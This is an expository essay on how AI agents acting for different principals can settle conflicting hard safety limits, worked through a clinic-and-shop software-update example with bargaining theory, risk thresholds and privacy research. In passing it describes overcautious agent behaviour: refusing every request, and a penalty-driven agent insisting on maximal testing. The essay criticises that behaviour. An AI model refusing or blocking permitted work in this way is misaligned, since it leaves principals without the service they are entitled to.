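# How AI agents acting for different principals should settle conflicting safety limits

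## Agents, principals and the case used throughout

An AI agent is a software system that acts for someone. It sends messages, edits files, places orders or negotiates a price, often without checking back at each step. Most agents in use today run on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When two agents act for different people or firms and their actions affect something both sides share, they have to settle on one course of action. Economists have studied the same problem among people since the 1950s as bargaining theory, and social choice theory deals with the related problem of combining many people's preferences into a single ranking. Much of that work applies to software agents too, but it is harder to apply when each side has told its agent that some outcomes are too dangerous to accept whatever they get in return, and the two sides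 fear different dangers.

The word *principal*, for the party an agent serves, also comes from economics. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, a protocol for coordinating agents of different owners, define a principal as the person or organisation an agent acts for and answers to. An agent selling a car talks to the buyer but works only for the car's owner. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call the buyer the counterparty. In their example, the owner asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and does not want the buyer to know that. A loyal agent keeps the lower figure secret and does not give in when the buyer threatens to leave. It also has to stay useful. An agent that refuses every request, even the owner's request for a summary of her own notes, protects her secrets but fails at its job. The limit in this example is a price, and selling the car for $11,500 would break it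 without injuring anyone. That is a reason to be careful when applying lessons from haggling to safety limits.

### When nobody stands above both sides

Agents can disagree without having different principals. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes a smart home in which several agents of one system may send conflicting commands to the same device. An arbitration agent resolves the conflict by applying fixed rules in order. If the safety agent has sent a command, that command wins. If not, an LLM chooses between the commands. If the LLM fails, the arbitration agent uses a score that combines each agent's track record with its priority, and as a last resort it chooses the command from the agent with the highest priority. This procedure always produces a decision because the designers set the priorities beforehand and they apply to every agent.

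Suppose two neighbours share a boiler and each has a system of this kind. If the safety agent in each system sends a command, both commands have top priority, and the first rule on the list does not determine which to follow. Adding a fifth rule to either system would not help, because neither neighbour has agreed to follow the other's rules.

Qian and colleagues call a setting multi-principal when at least two independent principals each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. A single principal can settle any dispute by fiat, but several principals need an agreement, a policy they accepted in advance, or an arbiter they all recognise. They also have less reason to trust each other's agents, which may follow a different safety policy, tolerate more risk, or gain from misreporting the facts. Each principal will also want a record that lets it verify afterwards who decided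 what.

Researchers use "multi-principal" for a second situation, and it is easy to confuse the two. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, mean by it one agent that serves several users at once, such as an office assistant that takes instructions from both the chief executive and an engineer. They write the assistant's task as a sum. For each action *a* that the rules permit, compute

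w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … ,

where U₁(a) measures how good the action is for the first user and w₁ how much that user counts, and then take the action with the highest total. The rules that define "permit" are strict. The assistant may not satisfy the engineer at the expense of a conflicting order from the chief executive, for instance, and may not pass confidential information to someone without clearance.

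Even this is difficult for LLMs. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that nearly all followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3, which had the best average score across all their tests, dropped only from 94.2% to 91.2%. But these tests measure whether a model follows a ranking that has already been set, and none includes a conflict between two users' safety limits. The weights and the ranking are set from outside, typically by the organisation that employs everyone involved.

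Two firms with an agent each have no such outsider. If one firm's agent decided that the other firm should count for half as much, the other firm would have no reason to accept the result. A shared assistant can also look at both sides' private circumstances if its users permit it, while a separate agent starts with its own principal's instructions and whatever the other side chooses to reveal.

### Code, homes and contracts

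The setting with the most evidence so far is the shared code base. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and submit changes as pull requests for approval. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written across 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time. When the researchers tried to merge a sample of simultaneous pairs, the text conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products. The study shows that agents' changes to the same project often overlap in time and fairly often conflict, but the second figure is not the rate for different principals, because two developers may both use Codex and one developer may use two products.

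Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of separate principals in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They wrote pairs of requests that two developers might plausibly make of the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while the other wants to be able to sort it in descending order, and each developer's agent rewrites the same line. On the pairs that the study labels contradictory, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied both 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each with one request and no knowledge of the other, satisfied both 16% of the time.

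Telling the agents about each other raised the figure to 26%, though the difference could be due to chance. The best message channel raised it to 32%. Having the agents take turns raised it to 54%, but such a queue would hardly work for hundreds of developers. When agents worked in parallel on contradictory pairs, each had done its own job correctly in more than half of the failures, but the two halves did not fit together.

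"Contradictory" is a strong word for these tasks, because the researchers made sure that every pair had a solution that satisfied both requests in full. They therefore measured how badly agents coordinate when nobody needs to give anything up. A real conflict of limits may have no such solution, but the result still matters there, because agents that miss an arrangement that suits everyone will presumably also miss some of the possible compromises.

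In a scenario from *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2020), one resident wants the living room at 20 to 22°C and another wants it at 25 to 27°C. They share one air conditioner, and no temperature suits both. *Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings* (2013) gives each person invited to a meeting a software "personal comfort agent". The agents agree on a temperature before the meeting starts and can renegotiate once it is clear who has come. The review *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) still lists explicit ways to resolve conflicts between residents among the things that designers of heating systems need to provide. Most of these conflicts are about comfort, but they can become conflicts about safety if one resident is frail and the cold endangers her.

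Between firms, the joint decision is usually a contract. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate supplier deals on a large scale, with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). A student team at MIT (2026) built a platform on which farmers and food buyers can reach a deal in 22 seconds instead of days. Private individuals can also delegate bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 real sales among 69 employees, each represented by a Claude agent. The limits in that experiment were asking prices and budgets. A contract can also cover matters where a mistake does more damage than a bad price, such as how quickly a supplier must repair a fault or who may connect to whose systems.

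### Lotteries and utility

In every setting, the agents choose among plans. A plan is a complete joint action they could agree on, including any payment from one side to the other. Few plans have a certain result, so a principal who agrees to one usually gets what decision theory calls a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, an update to a computer system might have a 95% chance of going smoothly and a 5% chance of causing an outage.

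Choosing between lotteries requires knowing how much more a principal likes one outcome than another, not just which one the principal prefers. Utility is the number that expresses this. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 100 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the principal finds a middling outcome for sure exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 70.

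The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of numbers to outcomes. People regularly break these conditions, but the theory is still the usual starting point for analysing bargaining, partly because it makes the arithmetic possible.

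Utility is not the same as money. Many people would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100, although the two are worth the same on average. For them, $50 has more than half the utility of $100, if getting nothing has a utility of 0.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale can also be chosen freely, as they can for temperature. Doubling all of a principal's utilities, or adding 10 to each, changes none of its decisions. So two principals do not necessarily benefit equally from a plan that has a utility of 5 for each. Bargaining theorists usually set each principal's zero at the fallback, which is what happens if the two sides fail to agree. A principal's gain from a plan is the plan's utility measured from that zero.

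### The update case

A clinic and a shop share one copy of a program that has a known security hole. An update that closes the hole is ready, but nobody has tested it. Each has an AI agent, and the two agents must agree on *t*, the number of days, from 2 to 12, to test the update before it goes live. Because there is only one copy, the update goes live for both at once. Neither side can install it without the other's agreement, and no third party has the authority to choose *t* for them.

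Each day of testing removes some faults but leaves the hole open a day longer. After *t* days of testing, the update has a (12 − *t*)% chance of causing an outage, so the chance is 10% after two days and zero after twelve. (In real testing, the risk would not fall so evenly, since the first days tend to find the most faults.) If the agents fail to agree, the clinic and the shop each move to a substitute that is safe but costly. This outcome, the fallback, counts as a gain of 0 for both.

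The clinic worries about outages. It gives a smooth update a utility of 10, an outage −90 and the substitute 0. After seven days of testing, the chance of an outage is 5%, so the clinic's expected utility is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. After *t* days, the same calculation gives the clinic a gain of *t* − 2. The shop worries about intruders. It gives an immediate repair a utility of 12 and subtracts 1 for each day the hole stays open, so its gain is 12 − *t*. A real clinic or shop would worry about both risks, but giving each only one keeps the numbers simple.

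Each has also set a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. The clinic forbids any plan with an outage chance above 6%, so *t* must be at least 6. The shop forbids leaving the hole open for more than 8 days, so *t* can be at most 8.

| Days of testing (*t*) | Chance of outage | Clinic's gain | Shop's gain | Clinic permits it | Shop permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 10 | no | yes |
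| 5 | 7% | 3 | 7 | no | yes |
| 6 | 6% | 4 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 5% | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 4% | 6 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 3% | 7 | 3 | yes | no |
| 12 | 0% | 10 | 0 | yes | no |

Both limits are safety limits and they conflict, so deferring to the more careful party doesn't settle the matter. Someone who fears an outage would consider another day of testing cautious, while someone who fears a break-in would consider it reckless. Like the two neighbours with the boiler, each agent has a safety rule for which it can claim priority.

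Any *t* from 6 to 8 respects both limits, but the clinic would prefer 8 and the shop would prefer 6. How should their agents choose? If the shop had allowed only five days of exposure, every *t* would break at least one limit. What should the agents do then?

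## Hard limits and risk tolerance

In the update case, five days of testing would suit the clinic better than moving to the substitute, but the clinic's 6% limit forbids it. The limit and the clinic's utilities are different kinds of instruction. The agent first uses the limit to rule out some plans, then uses the utilities to weigh the uncertain outcomes of the rest.

A hard limit is a principal's instruction that rules out a plan regardless of what else it offers. To apply the clinic's limit, the agent needs to know only how likely an outage is, not how much the clinic would gain or what the shop would pay.

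The more expected benefit a principal would give up to reduce uncertainty or avoid bad outcomes, the lower their risk tolerance. A principal with a low tolerance is risk-averse, and one who would give up nothing is risk-neutral. Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average, so this person gives up an expected £50 for certainty. The choice can still maximise expected utility, because utility need not be proportional to money. If the utility of a sum is its square root, £100 has a utility of 10, while a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of about 8.7.

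In the update case, the −90 that the clinic assigns to an outage already includes its risk tolerance. A smooth update has a utility of 10 and the substitute has a utility of 0, so if an outage has a utility of −*L*, the two options are equally good for the clinic when the chance of an outage is 10 ÷ (10 + *L*). With *L* at 90, that chance is 10%. A clinic that assigned −40 to an outage would accept a chance of up to 20%. The figure alone does not show how much of it comes from the damage an outage does and how much from the clinic's reluctance to risk one.

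The clinic breaks even at a 10% chance of an outage but sets its limit at 6%. That limit rules out three, four or five days of testing, even though each would leave the clinic better off than the substitute. A reservation value, the worst terms a principal would still prefer to the fallback, would have allowed all three.

### A large penalty is not a limit

Expressing a limit as a very large penalty lets an agent work from a single score, but it does not impose a hard limit, because a large enough payment can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the clinic's agent counts an outage as −1,000 instead of −90. Five days of testing then has an expected utility of 0.93 × 10 − 0.07 × 1,000 = −60.7, and the agent refuses. But if the shop adds a payment worth 61 to the clinic, the total rises to 0.3, which is better than the fallback, so the agent accepts a 7% chance of an outage.

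It also rules out six days of testing, which the clinic permits. That option now has an expected utility of −50.6, and even eleven days comes out at −0.1, so without a payment the agent would insist on twelve. Raising the penalty further increases both the price and the overcaution. With an infinite penalty, no payment would be enough, but the agent would refuse a 1% chance of an outage as firmly as a 10% chance, which is not what the clinic asked for.

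### What a 5% limit applies to

Suppose the clinic lowers its limit and tells its agent to accept "no outage chance above 5%". The agents can't agree on whether to test for six days, with a 6% chance of an outage, or eight days, with a 4% chance, so they consider tossing a coin.

If the limit applies to the plan that the two sides actually carry out, the clinic's agent must refuse the toss, because it could lead to six days. If the limit applies to the overall chance before the toss, the agent may accept, because half of 6% plus half of 4% is 5%. (Seven days also gives 5%, and the expected gains are the same, so the agents don't need a coin here. They might if a testing firm sold only blocks of six or eight days.)

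There is a decent argument for looking only at the overall chance. The 5% chance after seven days of testing is already an average over unknowns, because the program either has a fault that will bring it down or does not. A patient who depends on the clinic's computers faces the same chance of an outage whether part of the uncertainty comes from a coin or all of it comes from the code.

But the coin lands before the update goes live. If it lands on six days, the clinic has to go ahead with an update it knows is over its limit, which gives it a reason to back out. Averaging also allows strange bargains, such as a toss between two days and twelve days, where the overall outage chance is also 5% but one side of the coin leads to a 10% chance. Unless the principal has said otherwise, it seems safer for an agent to check every plan that a draw could select.

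A third reading concerns the total risk over many deals. Suppose the clinic's agent agrees to ten updates in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of an outage. The chance of at least one outage that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The clinic may feel that it never agreed to so high a risk, even though the agent respected the limit on each update.

If the clinic meant 5% for each update separately, seven or eight days of testing would suit both sides. If it meant 5% for the whole year, each of the ten updates could have an outage chance of only about 0.5%. Counting in whole days, each update would then need twelve days of testing, and no length would suit both sides because the shop permits at most eight.

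This calculation assumes the deals are independent. If the same hidden fault would cause all ten outages, the chance of at least one would stay close to 5%. An agent that knows about only one deal can't do either calculation, so under a yearly limit someone has to keep a running total and decide how much of the allowance each deal may use.

### An objection from moral philosophy

Philosophers face the same problem with moral prohibitions. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, they still have to decide when it is wrong to risk killing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that a ban on every such risk would rule out driving a friend to the airport. A ban that applied only when death was certain would hardly ever apply. The natural compromise is a threshold: an act is wrong if the chance of killing an innocent person is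 above, say, 5%.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith challenged this compromise with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save a group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who intends the deaths but absolutely forbids shooting one who is unaware of the danger. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

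Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the threshold is 5%. The threshold permits shooting either one alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. A defender of the threshold could reply that each shot should be judged separately, but this has the implausible result that shooting both skiers with one bullet is wrong while shooting them with two is not.

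Contracts can produce the same result. Two updates, each with a 4% chance of causing an outage, would pass the clinic's 5% limit if the agents agreed to them separately. In a single contract, the chance of at least one outage would be 7.84%, which exceeds the limit. A shop's agent that understood this could get both updates approved by splitting the contract in two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) propose counting the risk separately for each person the act might wrong. Each skier then has at most a 4% risk of being shot while innocent, so you may shoot both. Michael Huemer, and later Jackson and Smith themselves, answered that the puzzle returns when one person bears several risks. The clinic's ten updates are an example, since every outage affects the same clinic. Huemer also objected that, under the proposal, exposing a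 great many people to risks just below the threshold is preferable to exposing one person to a risk just above it.

Other philosophers drop the threshold and rank acts instead. One option is to compare acts first by their chance of breaking the prohibition, and to consider everything else only if they tie. This gives consistent results in the skier case, but an agent that followed it would give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the chance of an outage even slightly.

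Another option is to keep the large penalty but cap the benefits. If saving lives can never add up to more than 100 and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, though enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. A clinic could apply this by telling its agent to count payments only up to a fixed amount. The agent would then refuse any deal that was sure to cause a disaster, but could still negotiate over deals that only risked one.

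Critics also call thresholds arbitrary, since nobody can say why 5% is right and 4% wrong. That matters less for a clinic than for a moral theory. An agent needs some figure to work with, just as drivers need a speed limit even though 50 is no more correct than 48. The problem of combined risks is more serious because the counterparty can exploit it. The clinic can reduce the problem by saying what the 5% covers, such as all updates in a calendar year. Someone could still move an update from December to January, but that is a much smaller loophole than splitting every contract.

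### How firm people's limits are

All this assumes that principals mean it when they call something unacceptable at any price. Psychologists use the term protected values for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that these values express absolute rules about actions, whatever the consequences. If so, people should care little about quantity, and someone with a protected value for forests may well say that cutting down a small forest is as bad as cutting down a large one.

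In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) interviewed 50 students, asking whether each of 13 situations was unacceptable however great the benefits. The students answered "never acceptable" 57% of the time. When the interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each forbidden action acceptable, they could for about half of those answers. Given the chance to revise, however, they changed only about 10% of their "never" answers.

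The students' limits on the items closest to safety were among their firmest. Of the students, 88% said it was never acceptable to build a public water system with pipes found to contain lead, and only 39% of those could think of an exception. Only 28% said it was never acceptable to eat tuna when the boats kill many dolphins, and 79% of those could think of an exception.

In a second experiment, 50 people answered online about a similar list and could choose among several kinds of exception. In 38% of cases, they said they could imagine no situation in which the action would be acceptable. They would accept the action to save a human life in 30% of cases, but for economic benefits in only 11%. In later experiments, people were also less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was smaller or less probable, although they claimed that quantity made no difference. Perhaps they had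 a harm of a certain size in mind when they said "never". A clinic that says "no outages, ever" may likewise be thinking of a bad outage with a real chance of happening, so its agent should ask before rejecting a plan with a 0.01% chance of a ten-minute interruption.

Even if most such rules have some exception, a counterparty that raises its offer can find that this backfires, as Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) showed in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All participants opposed the compromises in these deals, but only some rejected them regardless of the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% took this absolute view of giving up land.

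One deal required settlers to accept withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank. A second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. A third added no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to many of them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one type of deal and used similar versions with the Palestinian groups.

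Settlers and Palestinians who opposed a deal but did not treat the issue as sacred objected less when the deal included money or another material benefit. Those who treated the issue as sacred became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition when such benefits were added. A sacrifice by the other side made them less angry and less supportive of violence. Among the Palestinian students, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, though such concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that a deal would work.

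An outage limit is very different from a claim to a homeland, and a clinic that chose 6% after meeting with its insurer will probably not be outraged by an offer of money. Still, the two groups in Ginges and colleagues' surveys reacted to the same offer in opposite ways, so an agent can't assume that offering more money will do no harm. A change of mind also doesn't always prove that the limit was never real. Baron and Leshner mention that negotiators sometimes pretend to have absolute values as a ploy, but people can also discover on reflection that a sincere rule was too broad.

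Baron and Leshner cite an old utilitarian argument that people should follow some rules strictly because they are bad at recognising the rare cases when breaking them would be right. That seems a good reason to give a negotiating agent a hard limit. The clinic may know that some payment would justify a 7% chance of an outage, but still prefer to make that decision itself, away from a counterparty arguing for it.

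### Whose attitude to risk an agent should have

Limits are only part of the clinic's instructions. Its agent still has to choose among the plans the clinic permits, weighing a smaller chance of an outage against other benefits, and that requires some attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two models. A proxy agent copies the risk attitude of the person it serves. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer has set or tightly constrained, and the user picks from a menu, as savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive investment funds.

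Whether to treat an AI agent as a tool or a proxy depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a very risky bet, and it pays off. If the client was cautious only as a way to make money, she has lost nothing, which fits the view of the agent as a tool. If she also cared about not running such risks, the adviser has taken something from her even though she is richer, which fits the view of the agent as a proxy.

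A proxy needs to find out its principal's attitude to risk, which is difficult. Economists often measure risk attitudes with a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rises from 10% to 100% down the list, and a risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times before switching to the riskier one. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

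Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed research on methods of measuring people's attitudes to risk and advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries. People are more cautious with real money than they expect to be, especially when the stakes are high. Different methods even give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. Attitudes also vary between areas of life, so someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may be very careful with a pension.

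A much cruder method, asking people a general question about how willing they are to take risks, worked better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitude to risk and predicted their choices in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users for a rating from 0 to 10, sorting them into a few broad classes and giving each class a ready-made agent, which could then adjust to particular kinds of decision. They expect this to do better than learning alone, but say the idea needs more research.

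They favour the off-the-shelf model overall, partly because it restrains reckless users and protects developers from liability. OpenAI funded the work. But they say deference to the user is most plausible when an AI acts as someone's representative, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does. An agent that bargains for a clinic is such a representative. A reasonable arrangement might be to start from a broad class, let the clinic correct it for this kind of decision, and have the developer exclude reckless settings. Hard limits are useful here too, because a clinic that could not put a number on its general attitude to risk can still set a limit of 6%. The agent's resulting attitude to risk can also affect how good a deal it gets.

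An artificial agent makes decisions on behalf of some human, but it may be unclear which one. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, and better questionnaires would not solve it. The agent could stand in for the individual user, or for a designer or regulator who controls how thousands of agents behave. Thoma shows that the right attitude to risk can depend on which of them the agent represents.

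Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. A designer, however, might have to settle 100 independent choices of this kind at once. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always choosing the gamble would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, insisting on the certain rescue looks unreasonably cautious.

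Users and designers sometimes share an interest in one setting for everyone because the agents' choices affect each other. Self-driving cars that coordinate may avoid traffic jams, for example. But LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a shorter account of Thoma's argument, stresses that the individual and the aggregate view can differ even when no agent's choice affects another's. A company that supplies agents to a thousand clinics may want them all to be risk-neutral because that gives better results on average, but a clinic may disagree because it has only its own computers to lose.

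When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, Thoma finds it attractive for the agent to adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. That advice would help little in the update case, because a real clinic fears both outages and intruders, and more testing reduces the risk of outages while increasing the risk of intrusion. The agent would still have to know which risk the clinic is more concerned to avoid.

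Repetition has opposite effects on the rescue centre and on the clinic's ten updates. Over 100 rescues, good luck in some offsets bad luck in others, so a designer who cares about the total can take more risk in each. But when the limit is on the chance of any outage at all, nine smooth updates do not offset an outage in the tenth. Thoma's argument gives the clinic some reason to accept more risk per update as the updates multiply, provided it can recover from an outage. If a single outage could close it for good, the clinic needs a stricter limit on each update.

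## Plans that no limit rules out, and the rule that the strictest limit wins

The clinic permits 6 to 12 days of testing and the shop permits 2 to 8, so only 6, 7 and 8 days suit both. Those three plans form the overlap, which is the set of plans that no principal's hard limit rules out. If P₁ is the set of plans that one principal permits, P₂ the set that another permits, and so on, the overlap is the intersection

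P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

A plan that no limit rules out may not be anyone's first choice. The clinic would prefer 12 days and the shop would prefer 2, but each of those breaks the other side's limit.

Agents that looked only for a plan ideal for everyone would miss most deals. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) studies problems in which each party has several goals, such as drone routes that a regulator judges on safety and an operator judges on cost. A plan is among a party's best if no other plan does better on one of that party's goals without doing worse on another. Often few or no plans are among the best for every party.

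In one of their examples, party A wants a point on a map that is close to both (1, 1) and (3, 3), while party B wants one close to both (3, 1) and (5, 3). A's best points lie on the line between its two targets, and B's lie on a parallel line, so no point is best for both. The parties could still agree on a point between the lines if each accepted one slightly worse than its best, and Zhao and colleagues add a "concession rate" for each party to measure how much worse.

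### How fast the overlap shrinks

Suppose five principals each independently accept 70% of plans. The chance that all five accept a given plan is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten principals, it is under 3%. But if the five principals have ten such plans to consider, the chance that at least one is acceptable to all five is 1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁰, or about 84%. For ten principals, it is only about 25%, so a larger group needs more plans to have the same chance.

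Real limits are rarely independent. Five hospitals that answer to the same regulator might all reject the same 30% of plans and permit the other 70%. The clinic and the shop, by contrast, reject different testing periods. Each permits 7 of the 11 possible periods, or 64%. Independent limits of that size would overlap on about 40% of the periods on average, but theirs overlap on only 27%.

When plans differ in just one number and each principal permits an unbroken range, the overlap runs from the highest minimum to the lowest maximum. An insurer that demanded at least seven days of testing would therefore reduce the overlap to 7 and 8 days. Comparing the principals two at a time is enough in such cases, because the overlap is empty only if one principal's minimum is above another's maximum. Pairwise comparison can fail for other kinds of plan. If Ann accepts suppliers 1 and 2, Ben accepts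 2 and 3, and Cara accepts 1 and 3, every pair has a supplier in common but no supplier suits all three.

Finding a plan that every limit allows also requires knowing the limits. Yang and colleagues tested whether LLM assistants serving several users could schedule a meeting. The assistant succeeded only if it found a time that suited every required attendee, and the attendees might not mention all their constraints at once. Models had trouble noticing what information was missing, and some chose a time before they had all the constraints. These assistants worked for everyone involved, and the limits concerned scheduling rather than safety. When agents have separate principals, someone may also be unwilling to disclose their limits.

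### The case for the strictest limit

If one hospital accepts a 6% chance of an outage and another accepts only 4%, it seems natural for both to use the 4% limit. When every limit is a ceiling on the same risk, applying the strictest one leaves exactly the plans that no limit rules out, because a plan that meets the lowest ceiling meets all the others.

The argument for making this a general rule has three premises:

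- People set hard limits to protect against serious harm.
- Nobody may expose others to a risk they have refused.
- Waiting is safe, so a party that wants to go ahead loses only some profit or convenience when another party blocks it.

If all of these are true, blocking a harmless plan does little harm and allowing a harmful one could do a great deal, so the most restrictive party should get its way.

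Waiting is not safe in the update case, because it leaves the security hole open. Similarly, locking a fire door keeps burglars out but can trap people inside during a fire. "Strictest" only has a clear meaning if the options can be ordered so that each is safer for everyone than the one before, and here they can't be.

The rule could apply to each risk separately. The strictest limit on outages is 6%, and the strictest limit on exposure is eight days, which would leave the three plans from six to eight days. But the rule would then only restrict the agents to plans that meet every limit. It wouldn't determine which of the three to choose, or what to do if no plan is left. The next section covers that last case.

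Whether a veto is safe depends on what happens after someone uses it. In this case the agents can always safely choose not to update at all, because each has a safe substitute. But if they choose this when seven days of testing would respect both limits, the clinic and the shop each give up a gain of 5. If there were no substitute, and failing to agree left the hole open, then blocking every plan would itself break the shop's limit.

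### Limits on one's own risk and limits on other people

The premise about refused risks is harder to dispute. A clinic is surely entitled to refuse a 7% chance that its own computers will fail, but the shop is just as entitled to refuse to run a program with a known security hole for more than eight days. The premise supports both limits and gives neither side a reason to override the other.

The case for letting the strictest limit win doesn't extend to every limit a principal might set. Suppose the shop also has a stock-keeping program on a separate computer, and the clinic tells its agent to reject any deal unless the shop tests that program for twelve days too. A fault in the program couldn't reach the clinic. The clinic would be restricting the shop without reducing any risk to itself, and the shop could reasonably treat the limit as open to bargaining. If the two computers shared a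 network, a fault might spread, and the clinic would have a much better case. One way to tell such limits apart is to ask whether the risk to the clinic would change if the shop ignored them.

The test needs some care because a principal may be protecting people who have no agent of their own. For example, the clinic's outage limit is partly for its patients, who face a real risk and for whom the clinic is responsible.

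Even a limit on one's own risk restricts other people when the decision is shared. The clinic's 6% limit stops the shop from updating after two days only because the two share one copy of the program. With two copies, each side could choose its own testing period and the limits would not conflict. Before two agents bargain over conflicting limits, they should probably check whether they can split the decision.

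### Shared photos as a precedent

The remaining premise, that limits protect against serious harm, depends partly on how people behave. The closest evidence comes from research on photos on social media. A photo of several people can embarrass any of them, but the person who uploads it usually decides who can see it. Researchers have tried to write software that combines the wishes of everyone in the picture. Their studies concern privacy preferences, not safety limits. Keeping a photo offline rarely puts anyone in danger, so if "the most restrictive wins" works anywhere, it should work here.

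Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, gave 50 people ten scenarios each. Participants imagined being in a photo and chose who should see it. They then learned that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer, and said whether they would give way. The researchers compared the answers with what different rules predicted. Letting the uploader decide matched people's choices least often, and majority voting did a bit better. A veto, under which a single objection keeps the viewer out, did better than both, because people often gave up sharing a photo that might hurt someone else in it.

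A more flexible rule, which Such and Criado designed, did best. It estimates each person's willingness to give way on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score means the person seems to find the photo sensitive and to care a lot about this viewer. In their example, Bob wants both Eve and Frank to see a photo and Alice wants neither to see it. Alice's willingness to give way is 0.55 for Eve and 0.43 for Frank, while Bob's is 0.34 for Eve and 0.71 for Frank. The software counts anything up to 0.5 as unwilling, so Alice gives way on Eve, who sees the photo, and Bob gives way on Frank, who doesn't. If both were unwilling, the software would hide the photo from that viewer. If both were willing, the majority would decide, with an extra vote for the uploader in a tie.

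A plain veto would have kept out both Eve and Frank. Such and Criado conclude that a veto is too restrictive because it treats a mild preference like a serious fear. Someone photographed in front of a monument may prefer that a distant acquaintance not see the picture, but hardly care if they do. The scenarios were imaginary and the researchers were testing their own design, but their explanation seems right, and it suggests that an agent should separate its principal's hard limits from mere preferences before claiming a veto.

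A larger study, *Sharing Policies in Multiuser Privacy Scenarios* (Fogues, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2016), also found that the strictest person carries extra weight. In it, 988 online workers judged disputes between other people, drawn from 2,160 scenarios. Participants chose whether to share a photo with everyone, with common friends, or only with the people in it. If the strictest person wanted the photo shared only with the people in it, the odds that participants chose common friends over that option fell by about 91%. If a majority wanted this, the odds fell by about 66%.

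The reasons people gave for their preferences also mattered. A warning of bad consequences, given in support of keeping the photo private, had the largest effect of the kinds of argument that Fogues and colleagues counted. Participants also felt more confident in their decisions when they knew why people held their preferences. But they were judging as outsiders and might have been less generous if the photo had been theirs.

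*Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 496 people who had uploaded a photo that caused a conflict and 537 who had been unhappy about someone else's upload. In about three-quarters of the 1,033 cases, either the uploader removed the photo or nobody did anything. Removal settled the conflict in all 338 cases where it happened, while doing nothing left it unresolved about 70% of the time. People cropped, blurred or replaced the photo in only 31 cases and restricted its audience in another 12.

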